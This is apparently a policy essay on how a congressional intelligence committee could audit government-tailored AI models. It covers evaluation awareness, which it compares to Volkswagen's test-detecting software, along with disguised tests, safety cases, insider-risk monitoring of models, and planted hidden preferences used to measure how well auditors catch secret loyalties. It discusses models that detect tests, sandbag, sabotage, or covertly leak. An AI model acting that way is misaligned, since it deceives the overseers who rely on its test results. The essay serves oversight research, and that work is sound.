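Access for reviewers doesn't necessarily let anyone else check their work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

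Private access can also lead to corrections. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes to the public report. A closed committee could likewise send an agency's test report back for correction and keep both versions, so that later members could see what had changed.

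### Models that can recognize a test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. A language model that can tell when someone is testing it raises a similar problem, even if nobody designed it to behave differently during tests. It may refuse an unlawful request from a committee's engineer and later carry out the same request for an analyst.

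Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize a test, may be more common in the company's models than it believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that good scores can also mislead because it is hard to tell whether a developer's training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

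The obvious remedy is to make the tests look like ordinary work. Engineers could take real requests from the agency's logs, change a few details and give them to a copy of the model on a network that looks like the agency's. The invented memos about politicians should have the right markings, abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The people who write such tests for a classified model have to read classified files, so a committee can't leave the whole job to outside researchers who lack clearances.

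Realistic tests help, but they can't prove that a model always behaves the same way outside them. A committee should be more suspicious if a model does much better on obvious tests than on disguised ones, because that gap is evidence that its ordinary scores overstate how well it behaves.

### Proposals for technical assurance

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 address parts of this problem, but most focus more on foreign attackers or misbehaving models than on a government that misuses its own models.

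One approach is a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. A developer breaks a broad claim, such as "this model is safe to use here," into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. Anthropic's August report takes this form, with eight main claims about misalignment. About nine pages cover the claim that Anthropic's models probably have limited covert capabilities, but less than one page covers the claim most relevant to secret loyalties, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

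Cotra thinks that talk of verifying such arguments is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful system would undermine human control. She is probably right about the general question. A committee could still ask for a narrower argument about a tailored model, with claims like these:

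1. The agency's list of changes is complete.
2. The training examples support those changes and nothing else.
3. The model's answers don't depend on whose political interests are at stake.
4. Nobody could have changed the weights, instructions or filters without leaving a record.
5. The agency can restore the earlier version within a day.

An engineer could show that any one of these claims was false without solving AI safety in general. Agreement that they were all true would be weaker evidence, because somebody might have missed something.

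Pistillo and Stix (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, accept a similar limit in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. They write that no evaluation can positively guarantee a model's reliability, and they recommend a kind of background check, in which testers look for warning signs such as sabotage, lying and deliberate underperformance. Agencies would decide beforehand what results they expected, then repeat the tests in more realistic settings, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work.

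They would also write the tests into other transaction agreements, so a company wouldn't get a production deal until its prototype passed. The Pentagon could add the test with swapped names at little cost, and Congress could require it to.

A second memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), proposes that the government treat models much as it treats employees who might leak or sabotage. Existing insider-threat programs mostly cover only people. The memo recommends testing each model adversarially for the job it will do, monitoring it continuously, and revoking its access if it shows disqualifying behavior.

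These measures would help if a foreign service had tampered with a model, but they would do much less about the model that protects the president. Both memos define misalignment as a departure from what a model's developers or users intended, and that model does exactly what the people in charge intended, so it might pass every check. The proposals also count covert whistleblowing among the behaviors to look for. That is reasonable, because a model shouldn't decide for itself to leak secrets to the press, but it means that reports of abuse have to come from people.

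The monitoring would be more useful to overseers if the alerts didn't go only to the agency. An inspector general could get a copy of each alert, and a notice whenever somebody changed the monitoring rules. The inspector general would also need a written description of the model's proper job, so that favoring a politician would count as "disqualifying behavior" even if the agency ordered it.

Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would test the security of developers' computers, and private security firms would try to corrupt frontier models. They also want logs that nobody can edit undetected and auditable records of training data. They thought that models couldn't yet pursue an attacker's interests on their own initiative across many situations, although future ones might, but a model could leave ten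 warnings out of a summary without that ability.

The intelligence agencies have the skills for this work, but they can't be the ones to certify that their own models have no secret loyalties. A committee could still use the method by having a trusted outside group give some test copies a harmless hidden preference, mix them with unaltered copies, and see how many of the altered ones the committee's auditors find.

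The result would show how much a clean audit should reassure the committee. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a given government model has a secret loyalty, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 60 percent of planted preferences, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If they catch only 10 percent, a clean audit lowers it only to about 4.5 percent.

### What a committee would need

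The testers' access matters most. They would need the government version, the public version it came from, the standing instructions, the training examples, the logs and a record of everyone who had changed any of these. They would also need the weights, or at least a way to run tools that examine the model's internals. They would have to work on computers that the agency can't read, and be able to test the version in use without advance notice.

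Two recent projects give some idea of the staff required. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week inspection of one OpenAI monitoring system. Two people read internal code and documents, interviewed about a dozen employees and wrote a 61-page report. They didn't evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

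That is roughly 6 weeks of one person's work for the smaller project and 27 for the larger. If four developers each updated a tailored model twice a year, the eight reviews would take 48 to 220 weeks of work, enough for one to five full-time testers. A committee would also want an engineer to run its computers and a lawyer to read the agency's secret opinions. Classified work is slower, and an uncooperative agency could make it much slower, so eight or ten people seems a safer guess. This would be a small expense for Congress, although people with these skills can earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing.

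The testers would need top secret clearances, and the committee, not the program's managers, should decide whether they have a need to know. Congress could write that into law and set a deadline for background investigations, which the executive branch carries out and could otherwise use to delay a tester it didn't like. The chair and the senior member from the other party should each choose some of the testers, and all of them should be free to report to any member. That would keep the president's ally in the earlier case from being the only person in Congress who knew.

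These reviews could also give the public a little evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report discloses. An intelligence committee could publish a similar statement after each review on whether the agency had withheld anything important. If the committee stopped publishing these statements, voters would have a reason to ask why.
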